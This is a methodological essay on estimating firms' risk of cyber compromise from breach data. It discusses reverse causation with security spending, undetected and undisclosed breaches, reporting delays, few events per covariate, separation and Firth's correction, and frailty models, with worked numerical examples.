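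Higher security spending can have a misleading association with more known compromises. Firms that expect attacks buy more protection, and firms that have a breach buy more afterwards. High-spending firms also have better monitoring, so more of their compromises become known.

Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, measured what firms buy after an attack. They matched 102 American organizations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 to organizations without an attack, by industry and number of employees. In 2018, before the attacks, the two groups had an average of 2.43 and 2.46 security products. By 2022, the attacked group had 6.51 and the other group 5.11.

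In 2022, the attacked firms had 27% more security products than the other firms, but there was no such difference in the 2018 data. An analyst who had only the 2022 data might conclude that the products were useless or worse. From 2018 to 2022, the total number of products did not grow significantly more in the attacked group, but the range of security functions they covered did.

The 2018 figures can also serve as a small case-control study. The number of products a firm had bought did not predict whether it would be attacked. The data don't show whether the products made no difference or whether the firms most attractive to attackers had bought more of them, so that the two effects cancelled out.

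Other covariates also change after a breach. *Learning from Digital Failures* (2020) fitted hazard models to 8,760 listed American firms and found that a breach raises the hazard that a firm sells off unrelated subsidiaries or replaces its chief technology officer. An analyst who records a firm's size or structure after a breach may therefore be recording an effect of the breach.

In *Where is IT in Information Security*, Li, Leung and Yue (2020) studied whether IT investment predicts later breaches and whether breaches predict later IT investment, using a panel of 260 listed American firms over eight years. They used a panel vector autoregression, which relates each variable to earlier values of itself and of the others. They found effects in both directions, and concluded that security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm is also aware of the threats and of how to counter them.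 The later published version, which covers 311 firms, measures awareness by counting security-related terms in regulatory filings, according to Gandal and colleagues. That count may reflect how a firm's lawyers write as well as what its managers know.

Using the previous year's spending to predict a firm's first known compromise excludes most spending in response to that breach. But a firm may discover an intruder in one year, spend heavily on the response and disclose the breach in the next. The analyst should therefore use spending from before the discovery, if the discovery date is known.

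Measuring security spending before the compromise doesn't remove the effect of expectations. If a defence supplier learns in 2023 that foreign hackers are targeting its industry, it may raise its security budget that year and still be compromised in 2024, with the threat causing both. Measuring spending earlier also doesn't correct for the better monitoring it buys, which makes a compromise more likely to become known no matter how early the firm bought it.

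### Attempts to isolate the effect of security

An instrumental variable can deal with some of these problems. It is a recorded factor that changes how much security a firm has but is otherwise unrelated to the firm's chance of an incident. Gandal and colleagues used guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. Of the 993 surveyed firms that knew of the guidance, 384 reported implementing it in full. The survey ran from July 2020 to March 2021 and asked about incidents in the previous 12 months, so firms had about two years to act before the period it covered.

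Among firms with similar size, sector and internet use, those that had implemented the guidance used 1.24 more of the 20 security measures in the survey. The estimates imply that these firms were also 5.8 percentage points less likely to have had an incident. If the extra measures explain the whole difference, each one lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 divided by 1.24, or 4.7 points. In an ordinary regression on the same firms, each extra measure raised the estimated chance by 2.3 points.

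One would expect this change of sign if firms buy security because of attacks. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 10 points per measure to an increase of about one. Gandal and colleagues call the evidence robust, which seems too strong for a p-value of 0.09.

Their method also assumes that implementing the guidance affects incidents only through the number of measures. They interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, but a vigilant firm probably also runs its measures better, for example by acting on alerts more quickly. The calculation would attribute that benefit to the number of measures and exaggerate their effect. Gandal and colleagues also discuss how some firms may have implemented the guidance in response to an incident, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

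The survey question covers attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Of the 993 firms, 46% had handled an attack in the previous year, but only about a tenth of those reported any harm. For large firms with high revenue that used cloud services and e-commerce, the model predicts an 81% chance of an incident with 13 security measures and 58% with 18. These figures far overstate the chance of a compromise. A measure that reduces the number of attacks a firm handles also may not reduce successful intrusions by the same proportion.

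Changes in the law are another possible natural experiment, because a firm doesn't choose when its state tightens the rules. According to Tilburg University, Strauss found measurably fewer incidents in states and sectors that introduced or enforced stricter standards. The university's notice doesn't include the size of the drop. States may also tighten their rules after a bad year, when incidents would have fallen anyway.

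A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Leung, Zhuang and colleagues ran a field experiment with firms in Asia and traced their low investment in security to a lack of awareness, incentives and outside support (*Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia*, 2020). A similar experiment could follow firms until their first known compromise, but it would have to be large. If a programme halved a yearly hazard of 2%, researchers would need to observe about 65 compromises, which would take more than 4,000 firm-years, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

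None of these studies records what firms spent on security. They count products or measures, or use total IT investment. Kwon and Johnson estimated costs from average market prices. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez used Bitsight's security rating of each firm, and found that the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings had 2.6 times the incident rate of the fifth with the highest. Such a rating may predict incidents better than a budget does, because it measures how well the firm is protected. But Bitsight sells the rating and also supplied the incident data, so an independent test would be valuable.

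### Looking for a measure of strategic value

Lee's case-control study of academics comes closest to measuring what intruders want. Lee compared 182 academics who received targeted emails in 2010 and 2011 with 188 who received ordinary malware, and classified both groups by research subject. Nearly everyone in the study worked in the same sector. The subject categories came from a British coding system for university courses, so they did not depend on who had been attacked.

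The odds ratio was 11.8 for social studies, which includes economics and international relations, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 26.7. It was 12.0 for the languages and literature of Asia, Africa and other regions, with a much wider interval from 1.5 to 94. Computer science had a ratio of 2.6, which was not significant, and medicine had one of 0.15. Lee points out that the association doesn't prove that the subject caused the attack. Still, the results suggest that intruders' priorities can be hard to guess, since an analyst who ranked subjects by commercial worth would probably have placed medicine and computer science near the top. Those priorities may also have changed since 2010.

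An analyst would similarly need a property recorded for every firm in the cohort before the risk period begins. Defence contracts are a reasonable candidate because governments publish many of them with dates and amounts. But the amount is a poor guide to secrecy, since a catering contract can be worth more than a small contract for radar software, and classified work may not appear. Defence suppliers may also have stricter duties to report intrusions, which would make their compromises more likely to become known.

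Export controls are a closer measure of strategic value than patent counts, because governments restrict products they don't want rival states to have. But the control lists don't identify the firms that make those products, and new technology may take years to appear on them. Patents are easy to count, but a published patent describes the invention, so intruders have less reason to steal it. Patent data also omit source code and trade secrets, which intruders can get only by stealing them.

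Indictments and government advisories sometimes name firms that foreign hackers have attacked. These documents are direct evidence of an intruder's interest, but using them to explain the same attacks is circular. Suppose 1,000 firms all have the same 5% risk, and 50 are compromised. An advisory names 25 of the 50, and the analyst labels those 25 as strategically valuable. All of the labelled firms were compromised, compared with 25 of the other 975, or 2.6%. The labelled firms therefore appear to have 39 times the risk of the rest, although the true ratio is 1.

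Using only advisories from before the risk period removes the circularity, but firms with an earlier known compromise must be excluded from a cohort of first compromises. That would leave only firms that attackers had tried and failed to compromise, and such attempts rarely become public. A more promising approach would be to have experts score each firm's assets on a fixed date, without access to its incident history. The analyst could then test whether the scores predict compromises after that date. Earlier compromises should be left out because the experts would probably remember the best-known ones.

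### How a missing covariate can reverse the effect of spending

A model that omits strategic value can estimate the effect of security spending with the wrong sign. In a hypothetical population, high security spending halves the hazard at every firm, and high strategic value multiplies it by six. Most high-value firms spend heavily on security, and most low-value firms do not.

| Strategic value | Security spending | Firm-years | First known compromises | Rate per 100 firm-years |
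| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 800 | 48 | 6 |
| High | Low | 200 | 24 | 12 |
| Low | High | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 800 | 16 | 2 |
| Both combined | High | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Both combined | Low | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |

Within each strategic value group, the hazard ratio for high spending is 0.5. Leaving strategic value out of the model changes the ratio to 5 divided by 4, or 1.25. The coefficient, which is the logarithm of the ratio, changes from −0.69 to +0.22, so spending that halves the hazard appears to raise it by a quarter.

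The size of the error depends on how unevenly value is spread between the two spending groups. If a low-value firm has a relative hazard of 1 and a high-value firm has 6, the average before any effect of spending is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 among high spenders and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 among low spenders. The high spenders therefore start with 2.5 times the hazard, which spending halves to 1.25. With an effect of this size, the estimated effect of spending changes sign whenever the high spenders' starting average is more than twice the low spenders'.

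An imperfect measure of value only partly corrects this. Suppose the analyst has an indicator, such as defence contracts, that correctly classifies 80% of firms in each value group, regardless of their spending. Adding it to the model lowers the estimated hazard ratio from 1.25 to about 0.96. Security spending halves the risk in this example, but the analyst would conclude that it makes almost no difference.

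The model without strategic value can still give correct average forecasts for firms from the same population, because high spenders there do average 5 compromises per 100 firm-years, whatever the reason. But the analyst can't use the spending coefficient to predict what happens when a firm changes its budget, because the change doesn't alter the firm's strategic value. The forecasts also fail for a firm known to be a valuable target. For a high-value firm with low spending, the model predicts 4 compromises per 100 firm-years, a third of the true rate of 12.

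## Compromises that are never detected or disclosed

Even a model with every relevant covariate would mix how often intruders get into firms with how often anyone detects and discloses the intrusions. The analyst records a firm as right-censored whether it has had no compromise, has an intruder it has not noticed (perhaps one who got in before the cohort began), or has found an intruder and told nobody.

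The detection probability, p, is the chance that a compromise becomes known. It depends on whether someone finds the intrusion and whether the news then reaches whoever compiles the data. If firms find half of all intrusions and disclose 40% of those they find, p is 0.2. A strict disclosure law could raise the 40%, but it could not raise p above 0.5.

The value of p also depends on the choice of database. *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 breach at Sabre, a travel company whose booking system other firms used. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded one event, at Sabre. State attorneys general recorded many, because each affected client had to report separately. A client with no other breach would be right-censored in a cohort built from the Clearinghouse data but would have an event in a cohort built from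 the attorneys general's data.

### The data give only a product

Suppose intruders compromise a firm at a constant rate of λ a year, and each compromise becomes known with probability p, independently of the others. For simplicity, those that become known do so at once. In a short interval of length d, the chance of a compromise is about λd, and the chance of a known one is about λpd. Earlier hidden compromises don't change these chances, because compromises are independent of one another. The hazard of a first known compromise is therefore λp.

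Counting the hidden compromises gives the same result. The probability of exactly n compromises in t years is exp(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!, and all n stay unknown with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over every n gives

S(t) = exp(−λt) × exp(λt(1 − p)) = exp(−λpt)

In the ten-firm cohort, with two events in 46 firm-years, the likelihood becomes (λp)² exp(−46λp), which is highest when λp is 0.043. The likelihood depends on λ and p only through their product, so the data fit equally well with λ = 0.043 and perfect detection (p = 1), λ = 0.087 and p = 0.5, or λ = 0.217 and p = 0.2. The yearly chance of a compromise is 4.3% in the first case and 19.5% in the last.

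A larger cohort would not separate the compromise rate from p, the probability that a compromise becomes known, because more firm-years only make the estimate of their product more precise. Since p can't exceed 1, the rate of known compromises is still a lower limit on the rate of all compromises.

### False differences between firms

When two groups of firms have different probabilities of detecting a compromise, the estimated hazard ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose both groups have a compromise hazard of 0.1, but the detection probability is 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. Their hazards of a first known compromise are 0.05 and 0.02, so the estimated hazard ratio is 2.5 even though intruders get into both groups equally often. With enough data, the confidence interval around 2.5 will be narrow, which makes the false difference look more convincing.

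Large firms probably have a higher p than small ones. They have more customers who might notice something wrong, journalists follow them, and their breaches more often exceed the size at which the law requires a report. In 2021, according to Avanzi and colleagues, at least 19 American states and territories required a report to the attorney general only if a breach affected more than a set number of residents, from 250 to 1,000. An estimated coefficient on firm size may therefore partly reflect differences in reporting rather than in the risk of compromise.

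Better monitoring can prevent some compromises, but it also makes those that occur more likely to be detected. If a monitoring system halves λ but raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, the estimated hazard ratio is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the system appears to raise the risk by a quarter. The earlier example, which left strategic value out of the model, also gave 1.25, so an analyst who sees only the coefficient can't tell whether it reflects better detection or the omitted variable.

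Disclosure duties can have a much larger effect. Indiana requires firms to report every breach that affects its residents, while Washington State requires a report only when a breach affects more than 500 residents. Avanzi and colleagues found that 7% of the breaches Indiana published affected more than 500 residents, compared with 90% in Washington. If firms report only what they must, Washington's rule would cut Indiana's list to about 7% of its current size. The hazard ratio between two otherwise identical groups of firms, one under each rule, could then be about 14.

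Australian data give a rough upper limit on p under a voluntary scheme. In the first year of mandatory notification, the regulator received 8.1 times as many notices as in the year before (a 712% increase). If the true number of breaches stayed the same, firms had previously reported at most one in eight of the breaches they should have. The share may have been lower still, since firms can't report breaches they never find.

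American states adopted breach notification laws at different dates, from California in 2002 to Alabama and South Dakota in 2018, so some of the rise in risk that Whitman and colleagues estimated for 2004 to 2019 may be a rise in p. The laws may also have changed λ. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that firms in states with stricter laws, and firms more exposed to breaches, increased their cyber-related investment afterwards. Comparing breach counts before and after a law therefore mixes the effects of more disclosure and better protection.

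### A single intrusion that lasts

The λp result assumes that a firm keeps having new compromises, each with its own chance of becoming known, so nearly every firm eventually has a known compromise. But a spy may get in once and stay for years, and if nobody finds that intrusion, the firm never has a known compromise.

Suppose each firm has only one compromise, at rate λ, which becomes known at once with probability p or never does. The chance of no known compromise by time t is then

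S(t) = (1 − p) + p exp(−λt)

This curve flattens at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. The table compares the two cases for λ = 0.2 and p = 0.3.

| Years observed | No known compromise, repeated intrusions | No known compromise, one lasting intrusion | Never compromised, in either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 74% | 81% | 37% |
| 10 | 55% | 74% | 14% |
| 20 | 30% | 71% | 2% |

When intrusions are lasting, the hazard of a first known compromise falls from 0.06 a year to 0.011 after ten years, although no firm has become more secure. By then, 74% of the firms have no known compromise, but fewer than one in five of these are uncompromised.

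If 70% of firms were immune and every compromise of the other 30% became known, the survival curve would be exactly the same as the one in the table. An analyst could therefore easily take the plateau as evidence of immunity. Medical statisticians fit curves of this shape to diseases that never return in some patients after treatment. Longer observation would show the plateau more clearly, but only evidence from inside the firms could show whether those with no known compromise are immune or had compromises that were never detected or disclosed.

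Real firms probably fall between the two cases. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand money, and a large firm can have several intruders over the years. The lasting case describes espionage better.

### Bitcoin-24.com and the last months of the data

Some compromises become known only after the analyst has finished. The Bitcoin exchange Bitcoin-24.com had a breach on 25 October 2012 that came to light 130 days later, on 4 March 2013. By then, as Moore and colleagues explain, Moore and Christin had already written the first exchange study, which therefore counted Bitcoin-24.com as unbreached.

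Adding this one omission to the nine breached exchanges recorded over about 39 exchange-years raises the breach rate from 23 to 26 per 100 exchange-years. Moore and Christin carefully described another 13 exchanges as having closed without a "publicly-announced breach". A closed exchange may have nobody left to announce one. If three of the 13 had concealed a breach, the original rate would have been too low by a quarter.

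Data on recent periods nearly always omit more compromises than data on earlier ones. Avanzi and colleagues found that by 2021 firms reported fewer than 15% of breaches in the quarter they happened, and about 80% of larger breaches within a year. Suppose intruders breach 100 firms every quarter and every breach eventually becomes known. At those rates, an analyst who sorts breaches by date of entry would see fewer than 15 from the latest quarter but about 80 from a year earlier. Breaches would appear to have fallen by four fifths when their number had not changed.

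Sorting by disclosure date avoids this error, but a commercial database adds another delay. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) examined 111,253 incidents compiled by the data company Advisen. The median time from an incident to its first notice was 33 days, and the median time from first notice to entry in the database was 538 days, partly because Advisen added many older incidents between 2016 and 2018. The paper also reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, and in all four versions the number of malicious incidents falls towards the end of the period covered.

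Analysts can correct for delay by arranging past breaches in a table, with a row for each quarter of occurrence and a column for each quarter of delay. The older rows show what share of breaches usually becomes known within a given time. Dividing a recent count by that share gives an estimate of the eventual total. Sangari and Dallal found in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* that such a correction turned an apparent recent decline into an increase. Delays also differ between industries, according to *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023), so a single correction for all firms could create false differences between sectors.

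The simplest version of this method assumes that delays stay the same. Avanzi and colleagues tested this assumption on notices to the attorneys general of eight states, for breaches between 2012 and 2021. In California, the average delay for breaches affecting more than 500 residents rose from 2.8 to 3.4 quarters. For small breaches in Indiana it rose from 2.2 to 2.9 quarters, while in Montana it fell slightly. If firms used to report 80% of breaches within a year and now report 70%, dividing the number reported by the old share recovers only about 88 of every 100 breaches. Avanzi and colleagues therefore let the delays change over time. Their corrected counts rise after 2020, whereas the uncorrected ones fall.

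The two corrected trends differ before 2020. Eling and colleagues find exponential growth in malicious incidents over two decades, while Avanzi and colleagues find a fairly stable number of breaches until 2020. The studies count different events, which may explain some of the difference. Advisen also draws on news reports and other sources that have grown over time, and correcting for delay does not remove that growth. Firms file the state notices under a fixed legal duty, so the trend in those notices is more trustworthy for breaches of personal data.

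Neither correction estimates p. A table of delays can show how many breaches will become known later, but it has no data on those that never will. Avanzi and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume something about the share of breaches that firms report. If that share is constant, reported breaches follow the same trend as actual breaches, but the actual number remains unknown.

### A test of selection bias

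Eling and colleagues used notification laws to test whether the incidents in the Advisen data are unusual. If firms had previously disclosed only certain kinds of breach, a law that forces disclosure should change the mix. They compared incidents in the half-year before each state's law took effect with those in the half-year after, for states with at least ten incidents in both periods. The comparison covered financial loss, the number of accounts affected, and the victim's revenue and number of employees. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the significant ones showed no clear pattern.

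Eling and colleagues conclude that selection bias is not a serious concern in their data. Their test is reassuring about the mix of firms but is little help in estimating how many breaches are missing. If a law raised p, the probability that a breach becomes known, from 0.1 to 0.2 for every kind of firm, the number of known breaches would double while the average victim stayed the same, and the test would detect no bias. The test also misses any bias that the law doesn't change, such as the bias from small firms' failure to detect intruders.

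With ten incidents in each period, a standard test has a good chance of detecting only differences larger than about 1.3 standard deviations. Financial losses are especially hard to compare because only 5,789 of the incidents have a known loss.

### Theft by states

The notices that Avanzi and colleagues studied, and the test by Eling and colleagues, both cover only personal data. Like Xu and Nguyen's California data, they can therefore miss thefts of source code or trade secrets, which may not trigger a duty to notify under these laws. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, note that many incidents never become public, especially if they involve no protected data.

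The delay studies can still show that discovery and disclosure take a long time even where the law requires prompt action, but not whether espionage takes longer to surface for the same reasons. Most states don't record when a firm discovered its breach, so Avanzi and colleagues could not tell whether slower discovery or slower notification caused the longer delays. For espionage, the time to discovery is probably more important than the time from discovery to notification.

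Some reporting duties extend beyond personal data. P'ng (2025) describes a rule that gives American defence contractors 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident, and a law of March 2022, known as CIRCIA, that provides for reports from designated critical infrastructure sectors. These reports go to government agencies, so they raise p for an analyst with access to the agency's records, but not necessarily for one who works from public sources. The duties also begin only at discovery, so they don't cover undetected intrusions.

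A single p for all compromises can therefore be very misleading. Suppose a firm faces criminal theft of personal data at a rate of 0.05 a year, with a p of 0.6, and state espionage at the same rate, with a p of 0.05. The hazard of a known compromise is then 0.03 a year for theft and 0.0025 for espionage. Espionage makes up half of all compromises but only 8% of known ones, so a security team that planned from the known cases would prepare too little for it.

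### Ways to allow for hidden compromises

An analyst should at least state a range for p and divide the known rate by both ends of it. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the ten-firm rate of 0.043 implies a true rate between 0.087 and 0.217 a year. Westland's listed firms had a known rate of about 0.5 first breaches per 100 firm-years. If p is between 3% and 30%, the range cited in that paper, their true rate is between 1.7 and 17 per 100 firm-years. That range is wide, but reporting only the 0.5 would hide an uncertainty much larger than the sampling error.

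A sensitivity analysis can show how much detection would have to differ between groups to explain a hazard ratio. In Kwon and Johnson's healthcare study, academic institutions had 2.2 times the hazard of others. Detection alone would explain this if their security failures were 2.2 times as likely to become known, which seems possible. A ratio of 20 would be harder to explain this way, because at most 5% of compromises in the comparison group could become known. Differences in detection can also make an effect look weaker than it is. Proactive investment had a hazard ratio of 0.96 per unit. If each unit also raised the probability of detection by a factor of 1.02, the true ratio would be 0.94, and the estimate would understate the protection.

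An outside estimate of p is better than an assumed range. A firm can hire testers to break in and record how often its staff detect them, although a test lasting a few weeks doesn't closely resemble a spy who waits for years. Disclosure has to be estimated separately. Suppose ransomware groups name 60 firms from a cohort as victims on their own websites, and 15 of the 60 have also published a breach notice. The estimated p for notices is 25%, provided that being named doesn't affect whether a firm discloses. Being named may well make firms more likely to disclose, in which case the estimate is too high for victims in general. Spies don't publish lists of victims, so this method can't estimate p for espionage.

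An analyst who has some outside information can include it in the model. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) does this for medical data, with one equation for the true number of events and another for the chance that each is recorded. The paper tested the method on diabetes visits, for which the true totals were available. On a common measure of fit, where lower is better, a model fitted to the true totals scored 450, the model that allowed for missing visits scored 749, and one that ignored them scored 37,400. The improvement depended on having enough prior information, such as a national reporting rate.

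*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) applied a similar model to tuberculosis in Brazil. In its simulations, a badly mistaken assumption about the overall reporting rate made the corrected counts inaccurate. Assigning a covariate to the wrong equation was another risk, and it is a serious one for firms because size and security spending plausibly affect both λ and p. An analyst who includes size only in the equation for compromises would attribute all the extra disclosures by large firms to extra compromises.

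## Few events and unmeasured differences between firms

Most firms go for years without a compromise, so a cohort would contain few compromises even if all of them became known. The small number of events limits how precisely any hazard model can estimate a rate, and makes it hard to tell whether firms with the same covariates face the same risk.

### Precision depends on events, not firms

With d events, the standard error of the log rate is about 1/√d. For the log hazard ratio between two groups with d₁ and d₂ events, it is about √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂). Neither formula includes the number of firms. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by exp(1.96 × standard error) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor.

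| Events | Factor for a rate | Interval around 0.043 a year | Factor for a hazard ratio, events split evenly | Interval around a hazard ratio of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.011 to 0.17 | 16 | 0.13 to 32 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.023 to 0.081 | 3.5 | 0.58 to 6.9 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.033 to 0.057 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

The formulas are rough for two events, where an exact calculation gives an interval of 0.005 to 0.16 for the rate. With ten events, an estimated doubling of the hazard is still compatible with no difference. The comparison is less precise when events are split unevenly between the groups. If 48 of 50 events fall in one group and two in the other, the factor for the hazard ratio is 4.1, so those 50 events are less informative than ten split evenly.

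A medical example shows that the number of events matters much more than the number of subjects. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) calculates how many hospital catheter episodes a Cox model with 21 coefficients would need to predict bloodstream infections. It would need 6,974 if 3.14% of episodes led to an infection and 15,912 if only 1.31% did. Either way, the data would contain a little over 200 infections. Westland's study of listed companies found about 0.5 first breaches per 100 firm-years. At that rate, 210 events would take 42,000 firm-years, more than that whole cohort supplied in eleven years.

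### How many covariates the events can support

Each added covariate means estimating at least one more coefficient from the same events. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes an early warning from Harrell and colleagues in 1985. They chose predictors from a list of 30, using data on 2,113 heart patients, 208 of whom had died. Their models performed very poorly on a second group of the same size. They concluded that a study needs at least ten events for every covariate it considers, including those it later discards.

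In *Importance of events per independent variable in proportional hazards regression analysis* (1995), Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues tested the effect of having few events per covariate, using simulations based on a trial with 673 patients, 252 deaths and seven covariates. They ran 500 simulations at each of several levels, from 2 to 25 events per covariate. As events became scarcer, the coefficients grew more biased, and the 90% confidence intervals no longer contained the true value 90% of the time. They found no sharp boundary but considered ten events per covariate the most prudent minimum.

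Later researchers disagreed about how many events per covariate a model needs. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, found that fewer than ten gave acceptable results in many situations, and that other factors mattered at least as much. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, identified one such factor, the presence of yes-or-no covariates that are "yes" for very few subjects. They drew repeated samples from the records of about two million British patients and fitted Cox models of heart disease. With two events per covariate, a model with three common covariates failed to produce an estimate in three of 1,000 samples, while a model with 12 covariates, several of them rare conditions, failed in 993. They recommend at least 20 events per covariate when a model includes rare ones.

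This recommendation applies to firms, because the properties that might attract a state-backed intruder are rare. The 31 incidents in Whitman and colleagues' cohort would support three coefficients at ten events per coefficient, or one at 20. Separate hazard ratios for each industry would alone need more than three coefficients.

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that statisticians now prefer to calculate a minimum sample size for each study. One widely used method limits overfitting, which makes a model exaggerate the differences between subjects. It requires enough data that the true differences are expected to be at least 90% as large as the predicted ones. This controls only the average result, and *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that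 a single model fitted at the recommended sample size may still have an unacceptably low chance of performing close to the target.

### When all the events fall in one group

Suppose strategic value divides the ten-firm cohort into two groups. The four high-value firms have both compromises in 16 firm-years, and the other six have none in 30. The estimated rates are 0.125 and zero compromises per firm-year, so the estimated hazard ratio is infinite, a situation called separation.

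The Cox model's partial likelihood has no maximum here. For a hazard ratio r, it is r/(4r + 6) times r/(3r + 6), which is 0.011 when r is 1, 0.060 when r is 10 and 0.080 when r is 100. It keeps rising towards 1/12 without reaching it. Software that searches for the maximum eventually stops without finding it, and Ogundimu and colleagues point out that the estimate it reports can depend on its settings.

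The evidence is weak even though the estimate is infinite. If all ten firms had the same hazard, there would be a 13% chance (4/10 times 3/9) that both compromises fell among the four high-value firms.

The estimated hazard of zero for the other six firms is also misleading. At a hazard of h a year, the chance of no known compromise in their 30 firm-years is exp(−30h), which falls to 5% when h is about 0.10. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 0.10 a year, close to the 0.125 estimated for the high-value firms. In general, the limit after zero events is about 3 divided by the number of firm-years. It is 0.6 a year for one firm observed for five years, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 300 firm-years without an event.

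### Firth's penalized likelihood

*Adressing Separation* (2026), which studies dropout from vocational training, lists some simple remedies, such as merging groups or dropping the covariate. With only two groups, either remedy gives every firm the pooled rate of 0.043 and leaves no way to measure the effect of strategic value.

Heinze and Schemper (2001), in *A solution to the problem of monotone likelihood in Cox regression*, adapted a better method that the statistician David Firth had published in 1993. It adds a term to the logarithm of the likelihood:

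log L*(β) = log L(β) + ½ log I(β)

Here β is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and I(β) is the information, which measures how much can be learned about β from the events. At an extremely high hazard ratio, each compromise is almost certain under the model to hit a high-value firm, so observing one there adds almost no information. I(β) then approaches zero, and the added term lowers the estimate.

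For the ten firms, the penalized likelihood is highest at a hazard ratio of about 8.8. Heinze and Schemper found that intervals calculated from the penalized likelihood are often preferable to those based on a standard error. The 95% interval calculated this way runs from 0.7 to about 1,200. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients with few deaths, used Firth's method on a separated covariate and obtained a similar result, a hazard ratio of 7.6 with an interval from 0.73 to 1,041.

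The finite estimate depends on the added term, which is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian assumption about β made before looking at the events. For the ten firms, this prior favours hazard ratios between 1.5 and 2, where a compromise is about equally likely to hit either group. It is not based on any knowledge of intruders or firms, and would be the same whatever trait the four firms shared. The estimate of 8.8 therefore comes partly from the two events and partly from the prior, which matters less as events accumulate.

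The method still performs better than an ordinary Cox model in simulations. In *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers*, the corrected estimates were unbiased in samples of more than 400 patients, while ordinary estimates were biased in samples of up to 600. The corrected model also produced an estimate more often.

Yearly probabilities need a further adjustment, because Firth's method pulls a logistic model's predicted probabilities towards 50% (*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials*, 2026). With yearly rows for the ten firms, the method gives 14.7% for a high-value firm and 1.6% for any other. These probabilities add up to 2.8 expected compromises over the 46 rows, but there were only two. The same paper describes a correction that shifts all the predictions until their average matches the observed rate.

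### Frailty

Two firms of the same size, sector and security budget can differ in risk, perhaps because one has a server that nobody updates. Statisticians call such unmeasured differences frailty. In the usual model, each firm's hazard is λ times its own multiplier z, which has an average of 1 and a variance of θ across firms.

Because the firms with the highest z tend to leave the group at risk first, the average hazard among the rest falls over time. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* calls the gamma distribution a popular choice for z because it leads to simple formulas. Averaging exp(−zλt) over that distribution gives

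S(t) = (1 + θλt)^(−1/θ)

and the average hazard among the remaining firms is then

h(t) = λ/(1 + θλt)

If λ is 0.2 and θ is 2, the average hazard starts at 0.2 a year and falls to 0.067 after five years and 0.04 after ten, although each firm's own hazard stays the same.

Frailty also makes covariates appear less important over time. Suppose high-value firms start with an average hazard of 0.2 and the others with 0.04, a ratio of 5, and θ is 2 in both groups. After ten years, the averages among the remaining firms are 0.04 and 0.022, a ratio of 1.8. The high-value group has lost its most vulnerable firms faster, so the two groups have become more alike. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* (Balan and Putter, 2019) plots such curves for several frailty distributions and explains that a covariate whose effect really fades would produce the same curves.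 When each subject can have only one event, it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

A cohort of first known compromises has this problem because each firm has at most one event. Lasting intrusions that nobody detects can also produce a falling hazard. Records of repeat compromises would help, because frail firms should keep having them. But in Balan and Putter's simulations, a fading effect often looked like frailty when each subject had only a few events. Limited data is another obstacle. *Individual frailty excess hazard models in cancer epidemiology* describes a simulation with 500 patients, 40% of them censored, as "very challenging". Whitman and colleagues also had 500 subjects, but at least 94% were censored, which left far fewer events.

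### What the Fortune 1000 figures imply

The Cyentia Institute's Fortune 1000 figures give some idea of how large these differences are. If each company had an independent 24.5% chance of an incident every year, about 94% would have had one within a decade, as calculated earlier, but the reported share was just over 60%.

A change in the rate over time can't explain the gap. The share of companies with an incident ranged from 18% to 28% across the 12-month windows. Applying the lowest figure to every year still gives 86% over the decade, and the highest gives 96%. For a given average, a rising rate slightly increases the total. Five years at 18% followed by five at 31% give 94.2%, compared with 94.0% for a steady 24.5%. Counting by calendar year makes little difference either, since that average was 23.5%, which implies 93%.

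The remaining explanation is that incidents are concentrated in the same companies, which company size only partly explains. Repeat incidents within a single year also suggest this concentration. The institute's published odds, averaged over the four quarters of the list, imply that about 15% of the companies had two or more incidents in a year. The share would be about 3% if incidents were independent and all companies had the same rate.

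A gamma frailty model reproduces both the 24.5% and the 60% if θ is about 2.8 and the average company has 0.43 incidents a year. Under this model, a company with no incident in ten years has a 3% chance of one in the next year. That is an eighth of the average for the whole list and a third of the 9% that a constant hazard would give.

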